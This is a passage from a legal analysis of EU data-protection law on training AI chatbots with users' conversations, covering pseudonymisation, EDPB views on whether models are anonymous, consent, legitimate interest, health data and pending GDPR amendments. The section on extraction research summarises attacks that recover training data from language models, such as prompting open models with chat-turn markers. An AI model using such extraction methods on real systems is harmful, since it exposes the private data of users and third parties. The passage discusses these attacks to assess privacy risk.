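A company that trains on its own users' chats is in the SRB's position because it holds the accounts. Moving the chats to a separate research team wouldn't change that, since the team is part of the same controller. An affiliate that is a separate legal entity has a better argument, but only if it can't look up the accounts, which is doubtful when the two companies share staff and systems. An outside laboratory might be in Deloitte's position, provided it can't identify users from what they wrote.

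### Why removing names is not enough

People explain their circumstances to a chatbot because the explanation improves the answer, and the same circumstances can identify them. Suppose Ruth's chat shows that her brother lives in a town of 30,000 people, takes lithium, has a bad back and has a sister who writes to his doctor for him. If one resident in 500 takes lithium, one in ten of those has a bad back, and one in three of those has such a sister, the expected number of matching residents is

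$$30{,}000 \times \frac{1}{500} \times \frac{1}{10} \times \frac{1}{3} = 2$$

The rates are invented, and the calculation assumes the characteristics are independent, but it shows how quickly ordinary details reduce the number of people who fit the description. One more detail, such as the brother's job, could leave only one person, and a neighbour or colleague might need only two of the details to recognise him.

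In *EDPS v SRB*, the Court of Justice discussed an earlier case of its own, in which an EU body had published a press release about a person without naming them. The Court had examined whether readers could reasonably identify the person by combining the statements with information on the internet. A company that removes the name from a chat therefore also has to consider what someone could find by searching for the remaining details.

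Language models have made that search easier. In *Beyond Memorization*, which the EDPB cites, Staab, Vero and colleagues asked language models to guess personal attributes such as location, income and sex from people's comments on Reddit. The best model's first guess was right up to 85% of the time. Knowing someone's city isn't enough to name them, but each correct guess leaves fewer people they could be. Models have improved a great deal since then, so a chat that seemed safe to share a few years ago may not be safe now. The legal test allows for this because it considers both the technology available at the time and how it is developing.

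A company could remove more than names, using software to replace the town with "a town", the drug with "a medicine" and the dose with "a number". But Ruth's most useful feedback was that the model had got a lithium dose wrong, and no model can learn that from a chat with the drug and dose removed. Details that are useful for training are often the ones that identify people. OpenAI's promise to reduce the personal information in its training data is worthwhile because it lowers the harm if somebody sees the data or extracts them from the model, but what remains is usually still personal data.

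### The Council's proposal on pseudonymised data

EU governments want to write a version of the Court's approach into the GDPR. The European Commission had gone further in November 2025 by proposing to change the definition of personal data itself. The EDPB and the EDPS objected in a joint opinion, arguing that the definition "should say what personal data is, instead of what it is not", as quoted by the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. They also opposed letting the Commission decide alone when pseudonymised data stop being personal.

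EU governments, negotiating through the Council of the EU, dropped the new definition in February 2026. One Council draft instead dealt with pseudonymised data in a new Article 29a, which included factors for judging whether a person is identifiable and a request for an EDPB opinion on when pseudonymisation works. By September the text had become more favourable to companies. Tar (2026), in *EU governments revise GDPR pseudonymized data rules in new digital package compromise*, reported a version under which pseudonymised data would not be personal for an organisation that can't identify the individual.

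The position that the Council adopted on October 21, 2026 puts this rule in a new Article 25a. Cornelißen (2026), in *Daten-Omnibus*, summarises its content:

- Pseudonymised data are not personal data for a third party that cannot identify the person behind them.
- If the third party passes them to someone who can identify the person, it is processing personal data again.
- A processor always remains subject to the GDPR.
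- The EDPB is to explain what pseudonymisation and anonymisation require in practice.

Most of this restates *EDPS v SRB*. The rule on processors matters for AI training because companies often hire outside firms to read and grade conversations. If such a firm grades Ruth's chat on the chatbot company's instructions, the GDPR applies to its work even if the firm doesn't know who she is. A laboratory that buys the same chat to train its own model could fall outside the GDPR if neither the text nor anything else the laboratory can reasonably obtain identifies her.

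Article 25a would therefore help buyers of chat data more than the companies that collect it, which would gain little because they hold their users' accounts. Rudl (2026), in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*, describes the new rules as a way to make AI training easier, which is probably right for buyers. It is less clear how many datasets of real conversations would qualify, since the condition about identification is as hard to meet as it was for the laboratory under the Court's test. The number will depend largely on the EDPB's guidance. A large market in chat logs could develop if the EDPB accepts the removal of names and account numbers as sufficient, but few logs would pass without heavy editing if it requires companies to test whether the text identifies people.

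None of this is law yet. Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against the Council's position, and Rudl expects the European Parliament to settle its own position in February 2027. The institutions would then negotiate.

### When a model is anonymous

A trained model consists of billions of numbers, called weights or parameters, which training adjusts a little at a time. It does not contain a list of chats. In September 2024 the Irish data protection authority asked the European Data Protection Board (EDPB) whether a model trained on personal data is always anonymous. The EDPB answered in December that such models are not always anonymous and that authorities must decide case by case.

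Some models can't be anonymous because their purpose is to provide personal data. The EDPB gives the example of a model trained to imitate a particular person's voice. For all others, it considers that information from the training data may remain "absorbed" in the parameters, in a mathematical form from which someone could recover it. The EDPB regards a model as anonymous only if two things are insignificant for every person whose data went into the training:

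1. the likelihood that someone could extract that person's data directly from the model
2. the likelihood that someone would obtain them by querying the model, whether on purpose or by accident

The assessment of whether a model is personal data covers all means that the company or anyone else is reasonably likely to use to get personal data from it, and it has to allow for a leak of the model. A filter that stops a chatbot from printing phone numbers can lower the likelihood that users get personal data through queries. It doesn't lower the likelihood that someone with the weights extracts the data, because they can run the model without the filter. Authorities may also expect more testing of a model that anyone can use than of one that only employees can use.

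The EDPB gives no figure for "insignificant", which makes it hard to judge a low rate of disclosure in a heavily used service. If a model revealed a particular private detail once in every 10 million replies, and the service produced 100 million replies a day, the detail would appear about ten times a day. Most people who saw it wouldn't recognise it or know it was true, which lowers the harm, but the likelihood of obtaining it from queries would be hard to call insignificant.

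The company bears the burden of proof. The EDPB lists evidence that authorities can examine, including the choice of sources, the removal of irrelevant personal data, privacy-preserving training methods such as differential privacy (which limits how much any one record can affect the model), and tests against known attacks. In a membership inference attack, for example, the attacker tries to learn whether a particular record was in the training data. Passing a test is evidence only that the model resists that type of attack. If an authority can't confirm from the documentation that the company took effective measures, it can find that the company has failed in its duty to demonstrate compliance.

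Read literally, the test seems almost impossible for a general chatbot to pass. In the example from Lambert's book, Llama 3.1 readily completed a sentence with the name of the person who was American president in 2006. That is information about an identifiable living person, and the model learned it from training data. So a chat model may fail the test because of the public web pages in its pretraining data, even before it is trained on any user's logs. The EDPB doesn't discuss this case. An authority might treat a president's name differently from a private person's diagnosis when weighing the interests involved, but the definition of personal data covers both.

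A reward model is more likely to count as anonymous. It returns only a score, so nobody can ask it for Ruth's brother's diagnosis, and normally only the company's staff can use it. But developers usually build reward models from language models, whose weights may retain text. Someone who already had a copy of Ruth's chat might also be able to tell from an unusually confident score that the chat was in the training data, and perhaps how she rated it. For most chats this would reveal little, and a company could plausibly show that the risk is insignificant.

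### The Hamburg authority's view

Five months before the EDPB's opinion, one of Germany's regional regulators, the Hamburg Commissioner for Data Protection and Freedom of Information, argued in *Large Language Models and Personal Data* (2024) that a language model stores no personal data. According to Digital Policy Alert's *Published HmbBfDI position on nexus between the General Data Protection Regulation*, the commissioner concluded that merely storing a model is not processing under the GDPR. People could still demand information, correction or deletion from a provider, but only for an AI system's inputs and outputs.

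Hamburg reasons that a model breaks a name into fragments, and that training turns these into statistical relationships with other fragments. The result "lacks the necessary direct, targeted association to individuals", according to a passage quoted in Bloomberg Tax's *Personal Info in AI Models Threatens Split in US, EU Approach* (2024). If the model produces a correct statement about someone, Hamburg treats the output as personal data, but not the weights that produced it.

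Denmark's authority took the same position. According to the law firm MoFo (2024), this means that people's GDPR rights can't apply to the model itself, and that a company may lawfully use a model in an AI system even if training it violated the GDPR.

Hamburg's view has practical advantages. It avoids creating a right to correction that would be difficult to honour, since nobody can point to the weights that hold a particular person's address. It also means that a company that downloads an open model doesn't have to work out whether it has become the controller of data about millions of strangers. But the argument relies too much on how the model stores information. A compressed file has no readable names in it either, but it is still personal data if someone can unpack it. The EDPB likewise says that information can relate to a person even if its encoding hides the relation.

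Comparing a model to a compressed file is apt for passages that the model reproduces reliably. For most of what a model learns, a defender of Hamburg's position could fairly object that a compressed file always returns exactly what went in, while a model mixes memorized and invented content. The dispute therefore depends largely on how often models reproduce passages reliably.

The two positions are closer on models that nobody can extract personal data from. The EDPB accepts that if a company trained a model unlawfully and then made it truly anonymous, the GDPR would not apply to the model's later operation as long as that operation involved no personal data. However, Hamburg assumes all language models are anonymous, while the EDPB wants evidence for each one.

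### What researchers have extracted from models

Much of the early evidence concerned pretraining. In 2023 Nasr, Carlini and colleagues spent about $200 on queries to ChatGPT and recovered more than 10,000 passages of its training text word for word. The EDPB cites their paper, *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models*. The paper weakens any claim that extraction always takes disproportionate effort, but it doesn't show what happens to users' chats and ratings, which enter training later and in different ways.

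Pappu, Porter and colleagues studied this later stage in *Measuring memorization in RLHF for code completion* (2024). They trained code-completion models and introduced examples at different stages of training. They then gave the finished models the beginning of an example and checked whether they produced the rest. The models were much less likely to memorise examples used for the reward model or for reinforcement learning than examples used in fine-tuning, which trained them directly to reproduce the text.

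A plausible reason is that fine-tuning a model on Ruth's chat raises the probability of each word in it. If the developer instead uses the chat to train a reward model, the chat model learns only from the scores the reward model gives its replies, not from Ruth's text. Each score is a single number, which carries very little information about any one conversation.

However, Pappu and colleagues found that most examples a model memorised during fine-tuning stayed memorised after the rest of RLHF. So a company can't rely on later preference training to remove a chat it used for fine-tuning. The researchers also tested a method that learns directly from pairs of preferred and rejected replies, without a separate reward model. Models trained this way were more likely to reproduce training examples than models trained with RLHF, probably because the method directly adjusts the probability of the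 replies.

These experiments are now old, and they used code, which contains more repetition than conversation. They also measured near-exact copying. Barbero, Gu and colleagues argued in *Extracting alignment data in open models* (2025) that this measure misses most of the training data that models reproduce. They used open models with published training data so they could compare the output with the originals. Their attack relied on the markers that separate a user's turn from the model's, which developers generally introduce after pretraining, when they teach the model to chat. Given only the marker that opens a user's turn, the model generates a user's message and a reply, which together often resemble an example from that later training.

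The researchers compared the texts by meaning, using a model that turns texts with similar meanings into similar lists of numbers. They conservatively estimated that approximate text matching would have undercounted the extracted data by a factor of ten. It could miss, for instance, a maths problem that came back with slightly different wording but was recognisably the same. Another model trained on the extracted data regained a meaningful part of the original model's performance.

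The models reproduced examples from reinforcement learning as well as from fine-tuning. This is surprising because reinforcement learning rewards a model for its answers and doesn't directly teach it to repeat the questions. This finding also complicates the reassuring result from Pappu and colleagues. Meta used real users' prompts when it trained its model to earn hearts, and users disclose the most in their prompts.

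The findings of Barbero and colleagues don't directly show that Ruth is at risk, because the training data were public collections of tasks and examples, not private chats. Similarity of meaning is also an imperfect measure of a privacy breach. If a model invents a woman whose brother takes lithium, the text could closely resemble Ruth's message without identifying anyone. But a paraphrase that kept the brother's town and job would expose him, and a test for exact copying would miss it. A company that wants to show its model is anonymous would need to test for identifying details.

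The attack is also easier on open models. Someone who downloads the weights controls the model's entire input, including the markers, whereas a hosted chatbot normally inserts the markers itself. This supports distinguishing models by who has access to them, as the EDPB does, although leaked weights would give an attacker the same control over a closed model.

### How the tests apply to Ruth

Ruth's chat is personal data about her and her brother while it is linked to her account. Deleting the link would probably not change this, because the draft to the doctor describes a particular patient, his condition and his treatment. Her thumbs down is personal data as long as the company stores it with her account or with the conversation.

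The risk that the final model reveals any of this depends on how the company used the log. If Ruth's chat was one of a million examples for a reward model, it is very unlikely to come out of the chat model. The risk is higher if the company used her messages as prompts for reinforcement learning, and higher again if it trained the chat model to imitate her corrected draft. The risk of learning from her follow-up message is somewhere in between, because that method changes the probability of words in a reply that mentions her brother's treatment. Nobody seems to have measured how much the model would memorise in that case.

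Suppose a stranger typed the opening of Ruth's message and the model supplied her brother's diagnosis, town and job. Under the Hamburg view, her brother could object to that output and to the stored log, but not to the model. Under the EDPB's view, the model itself would contain his personal data, and the company would need a legal basis to keep running it. He would first have to learn about the output, which is unlikely when it appears in a stranger's chat.

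## Consent and legitimate interest under the GDPR

Ruth's chat is personal data, so the company needs a legal basis before it can train on it. OpenAI, Google and GitHub rely on legitimate interest for typed material, but whether the law allows this is less settled than their privacy policies suggest. European courts and regulators have mostly looked at training on public posts, and people tell chatbots things they would never post. Legitimate interest is a plausible basis for training on ordinary chats if users can easily refuse, but a weak one for health data and for data about people like Ruth's brother, who never used the product.

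### What valid consent requires

Consent must be freely given, specific, informed and expressed through a clear affirmative action. In *Planet49* (2019), a case about cookies, the Court of Justice held that a pre-ticked box does not produce valid consent. A training setting that is already on when a user opens an account does not produce valid consent either.

Article 7 of the GDPR adds conditions for consent. The company must be able to prove that Ruth agreed. If it asks for consent inside a longer document, the request must stand out and use plain language. She must also be able to withdraw as easily as she agreed, so a company that collects consent with one tap can't make her write to customer support to withdraw it. Withdrawal does not make earlier training unlawful, but the company can no longer rely on her consent to use her chats in new training runs.

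Consent under the GDPR must be specific, so a provider can't use one button to get consent for both personal memory and training a shared model. A user might want the chatbot to remember that her brother takes lithium but not want her conversations used to train the next model.

Consent is probably not freely given if a company refuses to serve anyone who won't agree to training, since the chatbot can answer their questions without training on their data. Companies may sometimes be able to charge people who refuse. In *Meta Platforms v Bundeskartellamt* (2023), a case about Facebook's use of data from other websites and apps, the Court of Justice accepted that a company could offer users who refuse consent an equivalent service, for an appropriate fee if necessary.

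Valid consent gives a company a firm legal basis, but few companies want to depend on it. Wery (2026) notes in *Intérêt légitime et RGPD* that businesses often seek consent almost by reflex, although the conditions are strict and people can always withdraw it. Requiring users to opt in also gives the developer fewer chats, from users who may not be typical. Even legally valid consent may not express much of a choice if users barely understand what training involves, which is both an ethical and a legal problem.

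### Why the contract does not cover training

The Court of Justice also read the contract basis narrowly in *Meta Platforms v Bundeskartellamt*. The processing must be objectively indispensable for something integral to the service, and the company must show that it could not deliver the main subject of the contract without that processing.

Sending Ruth's question to the model passes this test, but training on it doesn't, because she has her answer before any training starts. The opt-out setting is also evidence against the company, since people who switch training off get the same chatbot.

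In its 2019 guidelines on online contracts, the EDPB took the view that contract is generally not an appropriate basis for improving a service. A defender of the contract basis could reply that users sign up for a product that keeps improving, and that a chatbot would soon be useless without improvement. Wery also points out that deciding what a contract objectively requires always involves some subjective judgement. But even if the provider promised to improve the chatbot, Ruth's own chat would not be indispensable to keeping that promise.

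Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, applied this reasoning to ChatGPT in April 2023. It ordered OpenAI to stop citing contract as its basis for training on users' data and to choose between consent and legitimate interest. OpenAI chose legitimate interest.

### The argument for legitimate interest

Three conditions must all hold, according to the EDPB's *Guidelines 1/2024 on processing of personal data based on Article 6(1)(f) GDPR* (2026), which the board adopted in final form on November 10. A company should assess them and document the result before it starts. Applied to chat logs, the company's argument has three premises:

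1. The company has a lawful interest in improving its model.
2. It needs users' chats to do this, because no less intrusive means would reasonably work as well.
3. Users' interests and rights do not override the company's interest.

If all three are true, the company can train on the chats without asking users for consent. The EDPB warns against treating legitimate interest as a last resort and against choosing it because it seems less demanding than the alternatives.

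### Whether the interest is lawful

Companies can usually show that their interest is legitimate. The interest must be lawful, clearly articulated, and real when the data is processed. It can be commercial, as the Court of Justice confirmed in 2024 in a case about a Dutch tennis association that had sold members' data to its sponsors. The EDPB's Opinion 28/2024 on AI models lists developing a chatbot to assist users as an example of a legitimate interest. Wery finds that the final guidelines recognise commercial interests more fully than the draft did, although not all legitimate interests carry the same weight.

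The weak point is clarity. Wery explains that an interest is the benefit a company seeks, while a purpose is what it processes the data for. "Improving our services" describes neither very well. The GDPR requires a company to inform users of the interests it relies on. Meta trained on hearts partly because they go with return visits. A company that did the same but told users only that it wanted better answers would be leaving out an interest it was pursuing.

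### Whether the company needs the chats

The gains that Meta and Cursor got from real use support the second premise, because their training methods needed users' text.

Showing that chats are useful doesn't show that a company needs them from everyone who hasn't opted out. The Qwen3 models improved with about 14,000 conversations that users had knowingly shared. A company could pay annotators, recruit volunteers, use synthetic conversations or delete identifying details first. The EDPB's draft *Guidelines 03/2026 on web scraping in the context of generative AI* (July 2026) recommend considering synthetic data before collecting personal data from the web. The draft doesn't apply to chats, but a company can ask its users for permission to use their chats, an option that a scraper lacks.

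How much a company would lose by asking depends on its size. Suppose a company needs 100 million messages to collect enough hearts for a reward model, roughly as Meta did, and only 10% of use comes from people who have opted in:

| Messages per day | Days needed with everyone's chats | Days needed with 10% opting in |
|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 100 | 1,000 |
| 100 million | 1 | 10 |

The small company would wait almost three years, by which time its data would be badly out of date. The large company would wait ten days, so it can't easily argue that it needs everyone's chats for this method. Its better argument is that people who opt in differ from other users, so a model trained on their reactions might work less well for everyone else. This is plausible, but the company would have to show that it is true.

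Necessity limits how much data a company may use, whichever legal basis it chooses. For example, a developer that needs 100,000 conversations should explain why it keeps 100 million. A company might object that the necessity requirement makes consent the preferred basis, although the GDPR does not rank the legal bases, but this objection does not address the limit on the amount of data.

### The balance with users' rights

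The third premise, which requires balancing the interests involved, is the most contested. The balance depends on the nature of the data, the effect on the people concerned, what they can reasonably expect, and any measures that reduce that effect.

The company can point out that better answers about lithium benefit other patients, that training doesn't single Ruth out for a decision or an advertisement, and that she can opt out. If it uses her chat only to train a reward model, the final chatbot is very unlikely to reproduce the text. Ruth also deals with the company directly, so it can tell her about training before she types anything, whereas people whose words a company scrapes from the web usually get no such warning.

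On the other side, Ruth wrote to the chatbot in private, about an illness, to get help with a message to a doctor. Opinion 28/2024 says that meeting the GDPR's transparency duties is not enough by itself to make people expect a particular use. Under the opinion, it also matters whether a company uses someone's input only to adapt the service to that person or to change the model for all customers. Ruth might expect the chatbot to remember the lithium, but she has less reason to expect it to affect the answers strangers receive.

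In *Meta Platforms v Bundeskartellamt*, the Court of Justice doubted that "product improvement" could override users' rights, given how much data Meta was processing, much of it from other websites and apps, and how little users could expect it. A chatbot company that uses only its own users' chats has a better case, but chats can reveal far more than a list of websites a user has visited.

The final EDPB guidelines probably help companies that rely on legitimate interest. Opinion 28/2024 had said that a company shouldn't count legally required measures as extra protection for users. According to Wery, the guidelines now allow the balancing test to include the GDPR's own safeguards and the positive effects of the processing. He argues that a regulator shouldn't replace a company's reasonable assessment with its own, but he finds the guidelines unclear on how far a regulator may go.

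The balance can easily favour the company for a request to fix a spreadsheet formula, but it probably doesn't for Ruth's message, especially since she has opted out. One log contains both kinds of conversation, so the legal argument depends heavily on whether the company can separate them before training. The company also has to give special weight to children's interests, and it may not know which users are children.

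### The cases about public posts

In May 2025 the Higher Regional Court of Cologne refused to stop Meta from training AI on the public posts of adults on Facebook and Instagram. The consumer organisation of North Rhine-Westphalia had applied for an urgent injunction shortly before Meta's planned start on May 27. After a preliminary review, the court accepted that Meta had a legitimate interest, that no less intrusive means would be as effective, and that users' rights did not override that interest.

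Several of the court's reasons apply poorly to chats:

| Reason in the Cologne case | Does it apply to Ruth's chat? |
|---|---|
| Users had made the posts public | No |
| Users could object, or make their posts private | Partly: she can opt out, but the chat was private to begin with |
| Meta had announced the training in advance | Yes, if the company told her clearly before she wrote |
| Meta removed identifiers such as names and email addresses | Partly: the brother's town, illness and family could still identify him |
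| Users had made their own sensitive data public | No: her brother has published nothing |

Meta had also announced that it would train on people's questions to its chatbot, Meta AI, but the ruling concerned material from public profiles. The ruling was made in urgent proceedings, so it did not settle the question even for public posts.

The privacy group noyb, founded by the Austrian lawyer Max Schrems, objected to Meta's plan from the start and argued that it required opt-in consent. The Court of Justice had already rejected legitimate interest as a basis for Meta's personalised advertising, and noyb saw no reason to accept it for AI with no fixed use. It also argued that Meta could not realistically remove someone's data from a trained model, so an objection made after training would achieve little. Meta's defenders can answer that advertising requires a profile of each person, whereas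 a language model is not meant to learn about anyone in particular. The point about late objections is stronger, and it applies equally to chats.

Ireland's Data Protection Commission (DPC) usually leads on such cases because many large technology companies have their European headquarters in Ireland. It does much of this work informally. The DPC's *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Innovation* (2026) describes a voluntary process, separate from formal inquiries, in which companies discuss products with the regulator before launch.

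Meta's plan went through this kind of discussion. In June 2024 the company paused it at the DPC's request, shortly after noyb had filed complaints in 11 countries. The DPC then requested the EDPB's Opinion 28/2024. In May 2025 the DPC let the plan proceed after Meta had agreed to clearer notices, a simpler objection form, more time to object, and measures to remove identifiers and filter the training data. It also asked Meta to report in October 2025 on how well these measures worked. Unlike a fine imposed years later, informal supervision can improve a product before anyone's data go into it, but it doesn't produce a formal decision on whether the processing is lawful.

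The DPC was tougher on X, which had begun using European users' public posts to train its chatbot Grok in May 2024. In August, the DPC asked Ireland's High Court for an urgent order. X suspended the training, and in September it agreed never to train Grok on the posts it had collected for this purpose between May 7 and August 1. The proceedings ended without a ruling on legitimate interest. In April 2025, the DPC opened a formal inquiry into Grok's training on public posts. X's opt-out setting covered conversations with Grok as well as posts, but the DPC's cases were about the posts.

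### Reusing chats for a new purpose

Under the GDPR's principle of purpose limitation, a company must collect data for specified purposes and may not later use the data in ways incompatible with them. If the company told a user from the start that it trains on chats, training is one of the original purposes. The company still needs a legal basis for training, but it doesn't have to show that training is compatible with another purpose.

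If a company collected a user's chat only to answer her and later decides to train on it, it must either get her consent or consider the link between the two purposes, the context in which it collected the chat, the nature of the data, the consequences for her, and safeguards such as pseudonymisation. It must also inform her before training begins.

A company could argue that answering questions and learning to answer them better are closely linked purposes. This argument is persuasive for a question about spreadsheets, less persuasive for health data that someone disclosed in private, and barely persuasive if the company had promised not to train on chats. The same compatibility test applies when a company uses conversations it kept for safety review to make its chatbot more engaging. Opinion 28/2024 does not address compatibility, so it gives companies little guidance on old logs.

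### The right to object

Ruth can object under Article 21 of the GDPR, but she has to give grounds relating to her particular situation because only objections to direct marketing are unconditional. Her brother's illness should qualify. The company must then stop processing her data unless it demonstrates compelling legitimate grounds that override her interests, rights and freedoms.

An opt-out setting is usually more generous than the GDPR's right to object, because the user doesn't have to give a reason. Opinion 28/2024 lists an unconditional opt-out among the measures that can help a company pass the balancing test for legitimate interest. A company that removes or hides the setting weakens its case for relying on that basis.

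The feedback exception is hard to reconcile with this. The company could treat Ruth's thumbs down as consent, but pressing a button to complain about a draft is not a specific and informed agreement to training unless the company explains this next to the button. If the company relies on legitimate interest instead, it has to argue that she could reasonably expect a use she had just refused. If her opt-out also counts as an objection under Article 21, the company would also need compelling grounds. A company could avoid most of the problem by asking "May we use this conversation for training?" after the rating.

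### Health data

Article 9 of the GDPR prohibits processing certain sensitive data, including data about health, religion, political opinions and sexual orientation, unless an exception applies. Legitimate interest is not one of the exceptions. A company that trains on the message about lithium therefore needs an exception under Article 9 in addition to its ordinary legal basis.

The possible exceptions fit chat training badly. One is explicit consent, but Ruth gave none and her brother was never asked for it. Another covers sensitive data that a person has made public, but sharing it in a private chat doesn't make it public. Scientific research can also qualify if EU or national law provides for it, but this exception is a doubtful basis for improving a commercial product.

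Filtering helps, but it can't remove all sensitive data from a large collection of chats. In a hypothetical set of 10 million chats where 1% contain health data, a filter that catches 95% of those would still miss 5,000. In *Meta Platforms v Bundeskartellamt*, the Court of Justice held that if a company collects sensitive and ordinary data together and can't separate them, even one sensitive item brings the whole set under the prohibition on processing sensitive data.

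A strict reading would make most training on chat logs unlawful without explicit consent. The Cologne court avoided a similar result for public posts by holding that, for sensitive data about other people, the prohibition takes effect only once the person concerned asks the company to remove the data. The Court of Justice similarly ruled in 2019 that the prohibition applies to search engines only through checks following a request. But a search engine links to pages that other people have published, whereas a chatbot company chooses its training data and can inspect it in advance.

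Under the strict reading, even answering Ruth is a problem, because the company has to process her brother's diagnosis to do so, and he hasn't explicitly consented to that either. Few people would want chatbots to refuse to help someone care for a relative. One could defend a tolerant reading for answering her, since she asked for the answer and it may help her brother, without extending that reading to training.

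### People mentioned in someone else's chat

Even a perfect opt-in system would obtain only Ruth's consent. She can't give explicit consent for her brother just because she helps him write to his doctor. The GDPR exempts purely personal activities, so it doesn't apply to Ruth when she writes about her family, but that exemption doesn't cover the company.

Legitimate interest is therefore almost the only basis the company could use for her brother's ordinary personal data, and the balance has to include his interests as well as hers. He has no account, so he can't change a setting. He benefits from the chatbot only through her, and he probably doesn't know the conversation exists.

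A company that gets personal data from someone other than the person it describes normally has to inform that person. It can skip individual notice if giving it would be impossible or take disproportionate effort, provided it protects the person's interests in other ways, such as by posting a public notice. This exception makes sense here because the company would have to find out who the brother was to notify him, which would intrude on his privacy more than leaving him uninformed.

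In *Russmedia* (2025), the Court of Justice held that an online marketplace must identify advertisements containing sensitive data before publishing them. It must also check that the advertiser is the person concerned or has that person's explicit consent, unless another exception applies. The case arose after an anonymous user placed an advertisement that falsely presented a woman as offering sexual services, with her photographs and phone number. Training on a chat does not publish it, so the ruling doesn't settle whether a company must make similar checks before training, but it makes it harder to argue that the company can wait for the affected person to complain.

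The company can protect the brother better by removing details about other people from its training data than by trying to contact them. It can also apply Ruth's opt-out to everyone she mentions, and keep it in force when she rates a reply.

### The Italian case against OpenAI

The case brought by Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, was more relevant to chat logs than the disputes about public posts were. At the end of March 2023, the Garante temporarily barred OpenAI from processing the data of people in Italy, citing among other things the lack of a legal basis for training and of age checks. OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in Italy and restored it on April 28, after expanding its privacy information, adding a way to object to training and introducing an age check.

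In December 2024 the Garante announced a €15 million fine against OpenAI. It found that the company had used users' personal data to train ChatGPT without first identifying an adequate legal basis. It also found that OpenAI had failed to inform people properly, to notify the authority of a data breach in March 2023, and to verify ages. The Garante also ordered a six-month public information campaign. OpenAI called the fine disproportionate, saying it was nearly 20 times the company's revenue in Italy during the relevant period, and appealed.

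Despite the size of the fine, the Garante's decision did not rule out legitimate interest as a legal basis for training on chats. A company can break the law by starting without an adequate basis, even if one was available.

In March 2026 the Court of Rome annulled the fine on jurisdictional grounds, without ruling on the merits, so it did not decide whether the training was lawful. OpenAI had opened its European headquarters in Ireland in February 2024, after most of the events but before the Garante's decision. Under the GDPR's one-stop-shop system, the authority where a company has its main European establishment leads on cross-border cases, and the Garante had already passed the file to the Irish DPC for any continuing infringements.

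### The proposed AI clause

In its Digital Omnibus proposal of November 2025, the European Commission tried to settle the legal basis by adding an Article 88c to the GDPR, which would have recognised that a company may rely on legitimate interest to develop and operate AI. According to the Council of the EU, the safeguards included an unconditional right to object and greater transparency. Digital Watch's *Proposed GDPR changes target AI development* adds that the necessity and balancing tests would still have applied.

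Accounts of the regulators' reaction differ. The slides *Unpacking the EU Digital Simplification Omnibus* report that the EDPB and the European Data Protection Supervisor saw no need for the addition. Agence Europe (2026), a Brussels news service, reported that they supported it if it came with safeguards. Both could be right if the regulators considered the addition unnecessary but acceptable with safeguards.

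Member states were more hostile at first. They explicitly rejected Article 88c in a compromise text of April 15, 2026, according to Agence Europe's *EU Council definitively closes door to use of personal data by AI*. Truth on the Market's *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee* (2026) explained that by June the idea remained mainly in the recitals, the law's explanatory passages. Recitals can guide interpretation but are not binding.

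Industry groups wanted the article restored. IVSZ's *Getting the Digital Omnibus right* (2026), a joint letter from business and consumer associations, argued that a recital would leave developers with long, uncertain assessments and that countries would interpret it differently.

About five months later, in September, the Irish presidency of the Council circulated a draft with a new Article 88bis. Spain wanted companies to still have to justify using real data, and to anonymise it. *EU-Staaten entscheiden über Cookie-Banner, KI-Training und Co* (Ströbele Romero, 2026) reported that Bulgaria, Latvia and Estonia objected to the GDPR having special rules for one technology. The Council still included the article in the negotiating position it announced on October 21 in *Digital rulebook* (2026).

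### What Article 88bis would change

*AI* (noyb, 2026) describes the Council's text as making processing "in the context of AI" automatically lawful. It says companies could use almost any personal data they hold, including old chats, because the law would assume their interest overrides people's rights.

Others describe the text as more limited. Cornelißen explains that Article 88bis would allow processing based on legitimate interest under the existing Article 6(1)(f), which includes the balancing test. *RGPD et IA* (Fernandez, 2026), an article on a web agency's site, reports that under recital 33a of the Council's text, developing or operating AI is not in itself a legitimate interest. A company would still have to name a concrete aim, show that it needs the data and weigh users' rights. On this reading, noyb is wrong that the processing would automatically be lawful.

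The concern behind noyb's claim is more reasonable. A legislature that singles out AI training as an example of legitimate interest signals approval, and regulators and judges may then give the company's interest more weight. EDRi's *The Digital Omnibus*, from a network of European digital rights groups, warns of a presumption that large-scale reuse of data is acceptable. ETUCE's *Students are not for Data Mining* (2026), a statement by European teachers' unions, makes a similar argument about pupils' data. A recital stating that approval is not automatic would reduce this risk but not remove it.

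noyb is also right that some of the safeguards add little. The Council's text refers to Article 21, on objections, and Article 24, on a company's general duty to comply, both of which apply already. Cornelißen notes one extension, since the right to object would cover AI processing on every legal basis. But the Commission had proposed an unconditional right, and the right in Article 21 is conditional. ETUCE had complained that the September draft contained no right to object at all, and Ströbele Romero reports that negotiators added it in a later version. For Ruth the Council's version would be weaker than the Commission's, because the company could refuse her objection if it had compelling grounds.

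The rules on sensitive data may matter more to chatbot companies than Article 88bis, which recognises legitimate interest. The Council would allow such data in AI training if they were incidental and not deliberately collected. A company that found any would have to delete them or, if that was technically impossible, keep them out of the model's output and away from third parties. In the IVSZ letter, the associations complain that the draft then under discussion excluded from this exception anything users give a model during deployment, whereas earlier drafts had excluded only personal data in prompts. They object that companies can't control what users disclose to a live system. If the final law keeps this exclusion, the exception would help a developer that trains on web pages but not one that trains on Ruth's chat. Article 88bis would then leave sensitive data, the hardest legal problem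 with chat logs, unresolved.

### How Germany voted

*Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* reported that Germany voted against the Council's position. This seems to conflict with noyb's statement, published two days after the vote, that the Council had approved the AI change with Germany's support.

The accounts are compatible if noyb meant support for the clause and not for the whole package. noyb's *KI* (2026), from September, reports that the German government wanted to go further and limit people's rights to information and correction against AI companies. Ströbele Romero likewise says Germany pushed hardest for wider changes to the GDPR. Germany objected to the final package partly because it protected trade secrets weakly and lacked an impact assessment for the new cookie rules. Its vote against the package is therefore poor evidence that it opposed easier AI training. Estonia also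 voted against the package, but it had objected to the AI clause itself.

The European Parliament is divided, and its position is due in February 2027. Its two lead negotiators are working through more than 1,500 amendments and disagree about the law's aim. Aura Salla, a conservative, says Europe needs real deregulation and will never have leading technology companies unless it allows them to use data. Marina Kaljurand, a social democrat, rules out compromises on data protection. The final law could keep Article 88bis, change it or drop it. Until the new law takes effect, companies have to justify training under the existing GDPR. Fernandez warns that a supplier who advertises AI as no longer needing consent would be making a false claim.

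## Deceptive terms, quiet changes and disclosure duties

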